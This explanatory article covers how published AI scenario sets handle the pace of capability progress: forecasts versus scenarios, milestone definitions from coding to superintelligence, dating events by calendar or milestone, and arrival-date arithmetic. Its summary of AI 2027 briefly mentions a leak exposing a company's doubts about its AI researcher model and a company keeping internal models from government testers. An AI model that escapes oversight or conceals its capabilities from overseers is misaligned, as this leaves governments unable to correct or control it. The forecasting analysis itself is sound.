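# Representing the pace of AI capability progress in scenario sets

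## What scenario sets are and why they must say how fast AI improves

A scenario is an account of one way the future might go, detailed enough to plan around. Climate scientists and military staffs have used scenarios for decades. In the 2020s, governments, think tanks and artificial intelligence (AI) companies began writing them about AI, because some decisions have to be made before anyone knows what AI will be able to do in five or ten years. Authors usually publish several contrasting scenarios together as a scenario set. For example, a set may include one scenario in which AI has hardly improved by 2030 and another in which it outperforms human experts at almost all mental work.

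Those two differ largely in speed. The IPCC's *Glossary S*, a list of terms from the United Nations' climate science panel, defines a scenario as based on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces, and its first example of such a force is the rate of technological change. In a scenario set about AI, that rate is almost the subject itself. If the writer doesn't choose a rate, each reader has to assume their own.

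### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast is a claim about what will probably happen. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain for each of a hundred days, anyone can count the wet days afterwards and score the service. A scenario is a supposition about what might happen. A shopkeeper beside a river can suppose a flood and ask whether the stock on the bottom shelf would survive, without first deciding that a flood is likely. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online forecasting textbook, distinguishes an ordinary forecast, which aims at a likely outcome, from any single scenario, which may be quite improbable. The IPCC (2007) calls scenarios "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods".

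Planners use several scenarios because a policy tested against only one may pass by luck. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, separates risk from deep uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because the outcomes and their odds are known. Under deep uncertainty, even the range of outcomes is unknown, and more data or arithmetic will not settle it. Planners can still test a policy against several different futures to see where it fails, which officials call stress-testing.

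### The main published sets

These are the sets that policymakers and researchers have had to work with, in order of publication.

- British officials drew up five scenarios for 2030 in 2023 and published them in April 2025, in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, to help policymakers find courses of action that survive a range of conditions.
- Also in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told one detailed story with two endings, as their best guess at how superhuman AI might come about and as a target for others to argue with.
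- Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, five scenarios with two endings each, which the think tank published in July 2025 so that policymakers, European ones above all, could stress-test their plans.
- In January 2026 the World Economic Forum, in *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026), presented four futures for jobs in 2030, meant for business leaders deciding on strategy and investment.
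- Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, set out four classes of scenario for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in February 2026, to give governments a baseline for how far AI might get.
- For the Forecasting Research Institute, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, described slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030 and in March 2026 reported what economists and others expected to follow from each.
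- The Government Office for Science replaced its first set in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*, five rewritten scenarios that it wants departments across the British government to share as a baseline.
- The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the nonprofit behind *AI 2027* released in July 2026, is a plan in story form, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) from 2030 to 2040.
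- In September 2026 Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, ran modest, substantial and extreme change through an economic model for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, so that people with different expectations could compare the consequences.

The textbook distinction between scenarios and forecasts, that only forecasts carry probabilities, does not hold across this list. Hobbs and colleagues, Korinek and colleagues and the Government Office for Science all decline to attach probabilities to their scenarios, but Karger's team asked for them in a survey. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of that survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance of being the closest match to 2030 and the rapid one 14%, which leaves 39% for the slow one. A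 ministry with a single budget must still decide how much to spend on each future, so if no probabilities are published, it will rely on implicit ones.

*AI 2027* is the closest to a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave predictive accuracy as their goal, and many readers took the title as a prediction of the year. In November 2025 the team added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians, the years by which they thought the odds reached one half, were somewhat later. The median is later than the mode when there is a long tail of possible late dates, as there is with AI. The team also thought that the progress they describe over 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster. Readers of a single vivid story can easily forget these qualifications, which is another reason to publish scenarios in sets.

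### The vocabulary of pace

Capability is what an AI system can do when given a task. Diffusion is the spread of that ability into use by people, firms and governments. For example, some of a bank's customers may still queue at the counter ten years after it launches an app. The Government Office for Science scores capability and adoption on separate scales. Its scenarios mostly assume that greater capability leads to greater adoption, but it warns that very capable AI could be little used if access is scarce or if laws, organisations and habits hinder adoption.

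The arrival date is when AI first reaches a stated level of capability, and takeoff speed is how quickly it then reaches a much higher stated level. A late arrival can be followed by a fast takeoff, and an early arrival by a slow one. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, forecasts the two separately. Its simulated takeoffs range from ones that take a few months to ones that stall until more computing power is available.

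A scenario's horizon year, the year whose state it describes, does not by itself fix the pace of AI progress. For most of the sets above, that year is 2030. A description of 2030 can be identical whether an AI arrived in January 2027 or December 2029, although people would have had three years to adjust in the first case and a few weeks in the second.

The horizon year is easily confused with the "time horizon", a term used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The horizon year is a date, but the time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a human would need, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. According to the British office, it was about twelve hours for software tasks in February 2026, at a success rate of roughly 50%.

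A branch is one path of AI progress within a set, such as a plateau or an acceleration. Several scenarios can share a branch. In the newer British set, for example, AI progresses equally slowly in the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, but they differ in who controls AI, how widely people use it and how much harm it does.

### One policy at two speeds

Suppose a government wants to help bookkeepers whose work AI is about to take over. It spends a year designing and funding a two-year course that retrains them as data analysts, so the first graduates finish three years from now.

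If AI that can do both jobs arrives in two years, those graduates finish a year too late, qualified for work that AI already does. If the same AI arrives in fifteen years and the course takes a new class every year, twelve classes will have graduated before then, and the first will have had twelve years of wages in the new trade. An evaluator would call the same course a waste or a success depending on when the AI arrived. The choice of trade also matters. If the government had trained electricians instead, the early arrival would have done less damage, but anyone laid off in year two would still have spent time out of work before the course finished.

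Much the same is true of a safety law. Suppose a law requires inspectors to test every AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and that passing it and hiring the inspectors takes three years. If a dangerous capability is two years away, there will be no one to enforce the law when it is first needed. If the capability is fifteen years away, there is time to hire the inspectors, but the threshold will become outdated because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed about half of AI progress in 2025 to such improvements. Lawmakers therefore need a law that works within months if progress is fast, but one that can be amended repeatedly if it is slow.

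The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that, in the rapid scenario, retraining support would raise the share of American adults working or looking for work by one percentage point in 2030, or about 2.76 million people. In the same scenario, they expected that share to fall from 62.6% to 59.1%, so retraining would reverse less than a third of the loss. It was still the most popular of the six policies they considered, with 72% in favour. These are the judgements of 69 people about an economy none of them has seen, and they are a better guide to how much of the loss retraining would likely reverse than to the size of either change alone.

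In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point by 2030 under modest change, and existing institutions need little adjustment. Under extreme change, nearly one in five cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) is unemployed, and the way people receive an income may have to change. They also point out that AI's effects on the labour market have been fairly muted so far, which is consistent with both scenarios because the effects may stay small or may only just have begun. Planners therefore cannot tell from today's employment figures which programme is right. The choice depends on an assumption about the pace of AI progress, which somebody has to write down.

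### No date for AGI without a definition

Both examples used phrases like "AI able to do both jobs", which at least name the work. Many discussions of the future instead ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, a definition vague enough that different readings of it can give dates decades apart.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest demonstration, an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions included the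 instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for every task and by 2116 for all occupations.

The two dates seem inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and the second date should fall close to the first or before it. A gap of more than sixty years also appeared in the 2016 and 2022 rounds of the survey. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it, but they suggest several possibilities. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and these concrete cases may have made them more cautious. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have confused capability with diffusion, estimating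 when employers would adopt the machines rather than when the machines could do the work, despite the instruction.

Even when the definition stayed the same, the form of the question changed the answers. On the version about tasks, researchers asked to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. These forecasts are now too old to supply dates for a scenario, but they are still good evidence of how far wording can move a date, even among people in the same profession surveyed at about the same time.

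Newer forecasts vary just as widely. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gave its panel a strict definition of AGI. The system must be on commercial sale and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. That same spring, according to *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project had a median of mid-2028 for what the project calls an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

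Those dates are 22 years apart, partly because Kokotajlo expects faster progress than most of the panel does and partly because the milestones differ. An AI could make a company's programmers dispensable well before it outperforms nine in ten lawyers and nine in ten accountants at a price their employers would pay, so one person could hold both forecasts without contradiction. A forecast such as "AGI arrives in 2035" is therefore incomplete without the tasks, the humans used for comparison and the cost.

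## Dating events by calendar or by capability milestone

After defining a milestone by its tasks, its human comparison and its cost, a scenario writer must place it in time. The writer can give it a date, which puts the scenario on a calendar clock, or give only its position relative to other milestones, which puts the scenario on a milestone clock. For example, a scenario on a milestone clock might have AI outdo the best programmers first and the best researchers some months later, without specifying the year. The choice affects how long the scenario stays usable and which outside events, such as elections, the writer can include.

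### Three ways to keep time

The simplest method is to describe a single year and leave out most of the path to it. The Government Office for Science does this for 2030, focusing on outcomes by that year because details about particular AI models could soon have been outdated. Hobbs and colleagues describe 2030 in four states: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Single-year scenarios suit stress-testing because they all describe the same year, so officials can compare them side by side.

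The main thing a snapshot lacks is the sequence of events. The British narratives contain only a few dates. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028, and a market correction begins in that year. In Transformation Economy, AI can automate most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029 onwards and has displaced a large proportion of cognitive workers by 2030. The text is unclear on whether employers had nearly two years to reorganise or a few weeks.

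*AI 2027* is a dated narrative. Its chapters each cover about a third of a year up to the end of 2026 ("Mid 2025", "Late 2025") and a single month after that. It was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped and written again the same way. The Plateau scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* moves in coarser steps. By 2026 a shortage of data limits progress, and by 2027 developers have turned to smaller, cheaper models that run locally.

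A writer who dates events has to check whether institutions can keep up. In *AI 2027*, the American government gives everyone working on the models of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, two months from May 2027 to get a security clearance. By July, when the clearances are due, OpenBrain has released a cheap version of its best AI to the public, and by September it has a much stronger AI. Without these dates, a writer might not have noticed how little the clearances would achieve.

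*AI 2027* dates events by season in 2025 and by month in 2027, even though its authors are less confident about the later period. Up to 2026 they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 in the scenario, AI speeds up AI research, which they consider much less predictable. The monthly dates therefore deserve less trust than the seasonal ones, although they look more exact.

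The remaining method is to drop the years and give only the order of milestones and the gaps between them. For example, in December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave AI a 30% chance of going from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence within one year, and a 60% chance within three. Someone who expects automated coding in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 can both use those figures.

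### Four milestones from coding to superintelligence

The dated story is based on a sequence of capability milestones. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) defined four of them. They assumed that the first, the superhuman coder, would arrive in March 2027 and forecast when the others would follow.

| Milestone | Definition | Month in the story | Forecast: median (80% interval) |
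|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Using 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each doing the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as its top coder | March 2027 | Assumed |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same advantages in speed and number | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
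| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Vastly better than the best human AI researchers, with the same advantages in speed and number | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Vastly better than the best human professional at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

A superhuman coder builds and runs experiments, but people still decide which ones are worth running. A superhuman AI researcher can also make that judgement, which researchers call research taste. In the story, an AI called Agent-3 becomes the superhuman coder. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, and keeps its own engineers to manage them. Agent-4 is the superhuman researcher. The story's table of milestones dates this step to August, but Agent-4 first appears in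 the September chapter, so even a carefully dated scenario can contain dates that disagree by a month.

A SIAR counts as "vastly better" than the best human researcher if the gap between them is twice the gap between the company's median and best researchers, measured in ratios. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the SIAR's work would be worth sixteen times (4 × 4) the best human's, before counting its speed or the number of copies. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland apply the same doubling to every cognitive task and compare the AI with a whole profession rather than one company's staff.

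The forecasts are much less precise than the story's dates. Superintelligence arrives in the story four months before the forecast median, and the forecast's 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond the end of the century. Kokotajlo and Lifland also gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the two milestones would arrive on the same day. A story has to pick one date from each range, and readers remember that date rather than the range.

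The months between milestones in AI 2027 are converted from estimates of human research time. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long each step would take if humans did all the research. For the step from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR), they thought about four years was most likely. They then accounted for AI doing much of the work, which reduced the estimate to about four months.

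### How the later ladder differs

The AI Futures Project reworked its sequence of capability milestones in December 2025, replacing the lowest one, the superhuman coder, with the Automated Coder (AC). The superhuman coder was defined by quantities (5% of the computing power, 30 times the agents, 30 times the speed), while the AC is defined by whether a company would rather lose its human programmers or its AI. The AC is a weaker milestone, so a forecast for one can't be used as a forecast for the other.

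The project later described the superhuman AI researcher the same way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

The new milestone is Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. On the 2025 ladder, the first milestone outside AI research was superintelligence, so a writer interested in lawyers or accountants had no milestone for when AI matches the best of them. The project keeps the SIAR and defines superintelligence much as before, except that the AI must now excel at "virtually all" cognitive tasks rather than all of them. It warns that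 its model's step from skill at AI research to general skill is very rough, so a date for TED-AI deserves less weight than a date for the Automated Coder.

### Converting one clock into the other

Counting months from a chosen milestone turns a dated story into a milestone sequence. In *AI 2027*, if the superhuman coder arrives in month 0, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's previous model in month −1 and the public gets a cheap version of the coder in month 4. The superhuman researcher arrives in month 5, a whistleblower exposes the company's doubts about the researcher model in month 7, and superintelligence arrives in month 9.

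Choosing a new date for month 0 and adding the gaps converts the scenario back to calendar dates. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2030, superintelligence arrives in December 2030. Every event moves by the same amount, so the pace doesn't change.

If progress is slower throughout, the writer has to stretch the story as well. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they have since raised. At 65%, they wrote, the takeoff that the story fits into 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid 2029. Dividing the time since the story's publication in April 2025 by 0.65 reproduces these dates. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication, which becomes about 32 months, or December 2027. The end of 2027 is 33 months after publication, which becomes about 51 months, or July 2029. The story's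 nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence become about fourteen.

Both methods change the dates of AI events but leave other events where they were. *AI 2027* sets its fastest months in a year when the United States holds no federal general election. If the story took place one year later, the presidential election of November 2028 would fall in month 8, between the leak and superintelligence. The politicians in those chapters would then be running for office, and a writer could hardly keep their decisions the same.

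Other events also follow the calendar. The US government's budget year starts every 1 October, regardless of AI progress. Chip plants and power stations take years to build, and advanced AI might shorten that time, but probably not to zero. In the 2028 chapters of *AI 2027*, AI designs new robots at superhuman speed, but people and machines still have to buy, assemble and transport the equipment to make them. *AI 2027* estimates that American factories build about a million cars a month, and that converting a tenth of those factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. When a writer converts such a story, the election keeps its date, the release of a new AI moves with the milestone, and the factory's completion date moves part of the way.

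The gaps may also change with the date. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated theirs by assuming that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training doesn't grow afterward. They argued that most obstacles that could delay a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have delayed the coder, so few remain once the coder has arrived. That reasoning applies to a coder that arrives early. If the coder takes until 2035, companies will probably have far more chips by then, and the delay may mean the research is harder than expected. A writer who adds nine months to any starting date for convenience should state the assumption that the gap stays the same.

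Properly rewriting a story tied to calendar dates takes a lot of work. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team could easily adjust the story's computing figures, but moving the events to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have been a large job, so they made few such changes. The story's timing was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but they left the story's timing unchanged.

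### A milestone that crosses an election

At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. By spring 2026, according to *Q1 2026 timelines update*, it was mid 2028. Suppose a scenario writer uses his median as the arrival date, reading "late 2029" as November and "mid 2028" as June. The milestone moves 17 months earlier, and several events with fixed dates that came before it now come after it. The chip plant here is invented, but the other dates are real.

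| Event with a fixed date | If the AC arrives in June 2028 | If the AC arrives in November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 7 November 2028 | 5 months after the AC | 12 months before |
| New presidential term, 20 January 2029 | 7 months after | 10 months before |
| New chip plant opens, March 2029 | 9 months after | 8 months before |
| US budget year begins, 1 October 2029 | 16 months after | 1 month before |

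In the November 2029 version, the 2028 presidential election takes place before the event. The winner then has ten months in office to appoint officials and shape a budget before having to deal with it. The company also has the new plant's chips to run its automated coders.

In the June 2028 version, the AI arrives during a presidential campaign. The sitting president cannot run for a third term and has seven months left in office. Both candidates have to take a position on the new AI, but neither can act on it until January. The plant is still under construction, so the company can run fewer copies of its coder, which might slow progress in the months that follow.

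The difference is clearer at the later milestones, which can be dated by adding the gaps from *AI 2027*. These gaps will be somewhat too short because the Automated Coder is easier to reach than the superhuman coder. If the Automated Coder arrives in June 2028, the superhuman researcher follows in November, the month of the election, and superintelligence in March 2029. The fastest stretch of AI progress then includes the ten-week transition between administrations. If the Automated Coder arrives in November 2029, the same two milestones fall in April and August 2030, when the president has been in office for more than a year.

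A scenario needs two dates for a milestone that a company reaches internally, one for when the company reaches it and another for when outsiders find out, because voters can only respond to what they know about. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines the superhuman coder's arrival as the moment when the leading company has it internally. It estimates that a company's public models lag its internal ones by about five weeks, with an 80% interval from one week to six months. If the company has its Automated Coder in June 2028, a five-week lag would make it public in July, and a six-month lag would make it public in December, after the vote.

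By August 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved again, to November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). With the same gaps between milestones, superintelligence would arrive in August 2028, and every milestone would fall before the election. A writer who had built the story around a divided transition in Washington would have to start over. A story built around "an Automated Coder arrives during a presidential campaign" would still be useful to study, though as a less likely case.

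### Where dated stories and milestones fail

Readers tend to dismiss a scenario with dates when one of its events doesn't happen on time. The title of *AI 2027* encourages this, although its authors' median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. A missed date is evidence about the pace of progress, but only weak evidence about much else in the scenario, such as whether a government would learn of a dangerous AI in time or whether a rival would try to steal it.

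Dropping the scenario early could have been a mistake even on the question of pace. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that its new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its old one, which could reasonably have led someone to rule out 2027. But by November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much.

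Milestones do not expire like this, but they can be too vague for anyone to tell whether AI has reached them. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the author first had to make this prediction precise enough to test. The author gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished that it had also named intermediate steps. Scenarios also need early milestones that readers can recognise, so that they have warning of the later ones.

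The Automated Coder milestone is precisely defined but hard to observe, because no company is likely to fire all its programmers just to show that it would rather do so than give up its AI. Forecasters therefore look for a measurable proxy. METR's time horizon was the obvious candidate, but Lifland and colleagues admit that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and Kokotajlo's guess is that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The current uplift is also disputed. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026, and Kokotajlo settled on 2. Since informed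 estimates of current uplift differ by more than a factor of three, forecasters may well disagree about when it will reach 20.

Secrecy makes it harder to act on capability milestones. In *AI 2027*, the public first hears of Agent-4 in October 2027, from a leak. British officials have an agreement to test OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company counts only public release as deployment, so the officials learn nothing about the models it uses internally. A ministry plan meant to start when AI reaches a given milestone would fail in this scenario, because the ministry wouldn't know the milestone had been reached.

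In 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up overall progress 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They follow the subject full time, and METR's report did more than anything else to change their minds. Most ministries will be further behind, so a scenario that dates events by milestone should attach a public sign to each one, such as a product release or an outside evaluator's report.

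### The precedent of warming levels

Climate scientists faced a similar choice. The IPCC's sixth assessment report (2021–2023) gives many impacts by level of global warming as well as by year. For example, extreme heat that occurred about once a decade on land before industrialisation would occur about four times a decade at 1.5°C of warming and between five and six times at 2°C. The panel estimates separately when the world will reach 2°C. Its best estimate is the early 2040s with very high emissions and about ten years later with intermediate emissions.

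Separating a milestone's effects from its date is useful for AI for the same reason it is useful for climate. People who disagree about emissions can use the same study of how 2°C of warming affects harvests, and the study remains useful when the emissions forecast changes. Similarly, a study of how an Automated Coder affects the market for programmers remains useful when Kokotajlo revises his median forecast for its arrival.

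The first problem with the analogy to warming is measurement. Warming has a single agreed scale, based on data from thousands of public weather stations and ocean buoys. Even so, scientists can confirm that the world has crossed a warming level only about a decade afterwards, because the IPCC averages temperatures over twenty years. AI capability has no such scale, and some of the best tools for measuring it belong to the companies whose systems are being measured.

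The path to a given level also matters more for AI than for climate. Many physical effects of warming, such as the frequency of hot days, depend mainly on how warm the planet is and much less on how quickly it got there. Sea level is an exception, because the oceans keep rising for centuries after temperatures stop rising. The IPCC also recognises that the harm people suffer depends on how exposed and how poor they are at the time. The effects of AI more often depend on timing and circumstances in this way. Retraining courses and safety laws work only if there is time to set them up, so planners cannot estimate the damage from the level of capability alone.

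## How a scenario gets its arrival date

A scenario that uses calendar dates needs a year for its main milestone. The AI Futures Project calculates one with its AI Futures Model. On the model's public website, readers can replace the project's inputs with their own and see how the model gets from today's measurements to a date for the Automated Coder, the model's first milestone. The project warns that data support only some of the inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

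### From a trend to a date

The calculation extends a trend, originally METR's time horizon, until it reaches a level that would count as arrival. The simpler model that Lifland and Jurkovic published alongside *AI 2027* shows the arithmetic most clearly. In March 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take a person 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate, and they estimated that this time horizon doubled every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six working weeks, while Lifland thought ten working years.

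Going from 15 minutes to six weeks takes ten doublings, or 45 months, so the trend reaches six weeks in December 2028. Reaching ten years takes a little over 16 doublings, or 73 months, which moves the date to April 2031. The two forecasters agreed about the data and the doubling time, so the 28-month gap between them comes entirely from their choice of finish line. Both finish lines were midpoints of very wide ranges, with Lifland's running from one month to 1,200 years.

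The shape of the trend can matter even more. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on, which adds up to less than 45 months however many there are. On that assumption, the trend reaches the six-week horizon in August 2027, the ten-year horizon in April 2028, and any horizon, however long, by December 2028. The choice of horizon now affects the date much less, but the date depends heavily on the 10%, which was a judgement rather than a measurement.

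The project argues that the trend should bend upwards, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a trend that doubles at a steady rate never reaches infinity. In December 2025, Kokotajlo checked how much this assumption affected his forecast. With steady doublings, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the four-month doubling time of the most recent models, the date moved forward to 2030.

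Extending a trend by date assumes that whatever drives it will keep growing as before. But companies probably can't add chips, money and researchers at the recent rate forever, which would slow the trend. AI's help with research would speed it up. The model therefore measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements. It uses the trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then simulates the leading company to estimate when the company will have that much.

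In the simulation, AI takes over a growing share of the company's coding. Researchers can then set up experiments faster and find better algorithms sooner, which raises effective compute and produces an AI that can do still more of the coding. This loop is held back because experiments need chips as well as code, and because each improvement in algorithms takes more research than the last. The Automated Coder arrives when AI working on its own, with 5% of the company's computing power, could do as much coding as all of a present-day company's human coders working without AI.

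Nobody knows the right inputs, so the model runs the simulation many times. Each run draws a value for every uncertain input and produces one date. The median is the date by which the milestone has arrived in half the runs. The dates have a long tail of late arrivals because, as the AI Futures Project explained to a reader, the company's chips and staff grow more slowly later in the simulation. This slows the remaining progress in runs that have not yet reached the milestone.

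Forecasters then adjust the model's result by hand. In December 2025 Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet and for a possible shortage of training data, which the model does not track separately. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the August 2026 update, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, but their medians in spring 2026 were two years apart. Some of that gap came from their inputs. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the rest to "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents is heading.

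### Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue

The model uses anchors, which are quantities that forecasters can observe today and extend to the level they associate with an Automated Coder. Until August 2026 its only anchor was the time horizon. The AI Futures Project then added coding uplift and the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each author now gives every anchor a weight, and the model mixes the results.

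It is uncertain which time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and time horizons have also become hard to measure because METR is running out of difficult enough tasks. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is between three and four doublings above the bottom, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

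The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50%-success horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Horizons are much shorter on messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google.

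The method is still usable despite this gap, because a forecaster can allow for it by requiring a longer horizon on METR's tasks. Lifland had already done so in 2025. He thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of six months on real work, and converted that to ten years on METR's tasks, a factor of 20. A factor of 33 would add less than one more doubling to the required horizon. Naam's finding that the gap has been widening is a harder problem, because a fixed allowance doesn't account for that growth.

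Revenue is much easier to observe. The project relates it to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and finds that the leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than to do research, so it can rise without the AI improving. The project expects growth to slow and assumes revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's has grown tenfold a year for several years.

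It is also unclear how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. In December 2025 the project tried a cruder version, which started from the leading companies' revenue of about $20 billion and assumed it would grow 4.1-fold each year. On that assumption, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But a company could do without its programmers long before it earned that much.

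Coding uplift gets the most weight of the three anchors. The project thinks it can estimate the uplift that would correspond to an Automated Coder better than the time horizon or revenue, and it expects uplift to grow more steadily than the time horizon. The project chooses the arrival level for the other two anchors, but for uplift it supplies the present value and growth rate, and the model calculates the arrival level.

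### Working the uplift calculation

The project also published a version of the uplift method simple enough to do by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to programmers' speed, so the calculation subtracts 1 and tracks only the gain. It assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift at arrival − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's inputs are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at arrival, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Starting from August 2026, that puts the arrival of the Automated Coder in May 2028. The other rows of the table change one input at a time.

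| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at arrival | Growth in the gain | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 19-fold | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 19-fold | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 31-fold | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 6.3-fold | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 95-fold | 33 | May 2029 |

The 32 in the third row is the full model's median. Kokotajlo went lower because the model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. The choice makes little difference, since going from 20 to 32 takes less than one extra doubling. The estimate of today's uplift matters far more. The last two rows use the Anthropic staff's estimate and the top of the range in METR's study, and their arrival dates are 20 months apart. So although the project prefers uplift because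 the level to be reached is clearer, most of the uncertainty is now about the current level.

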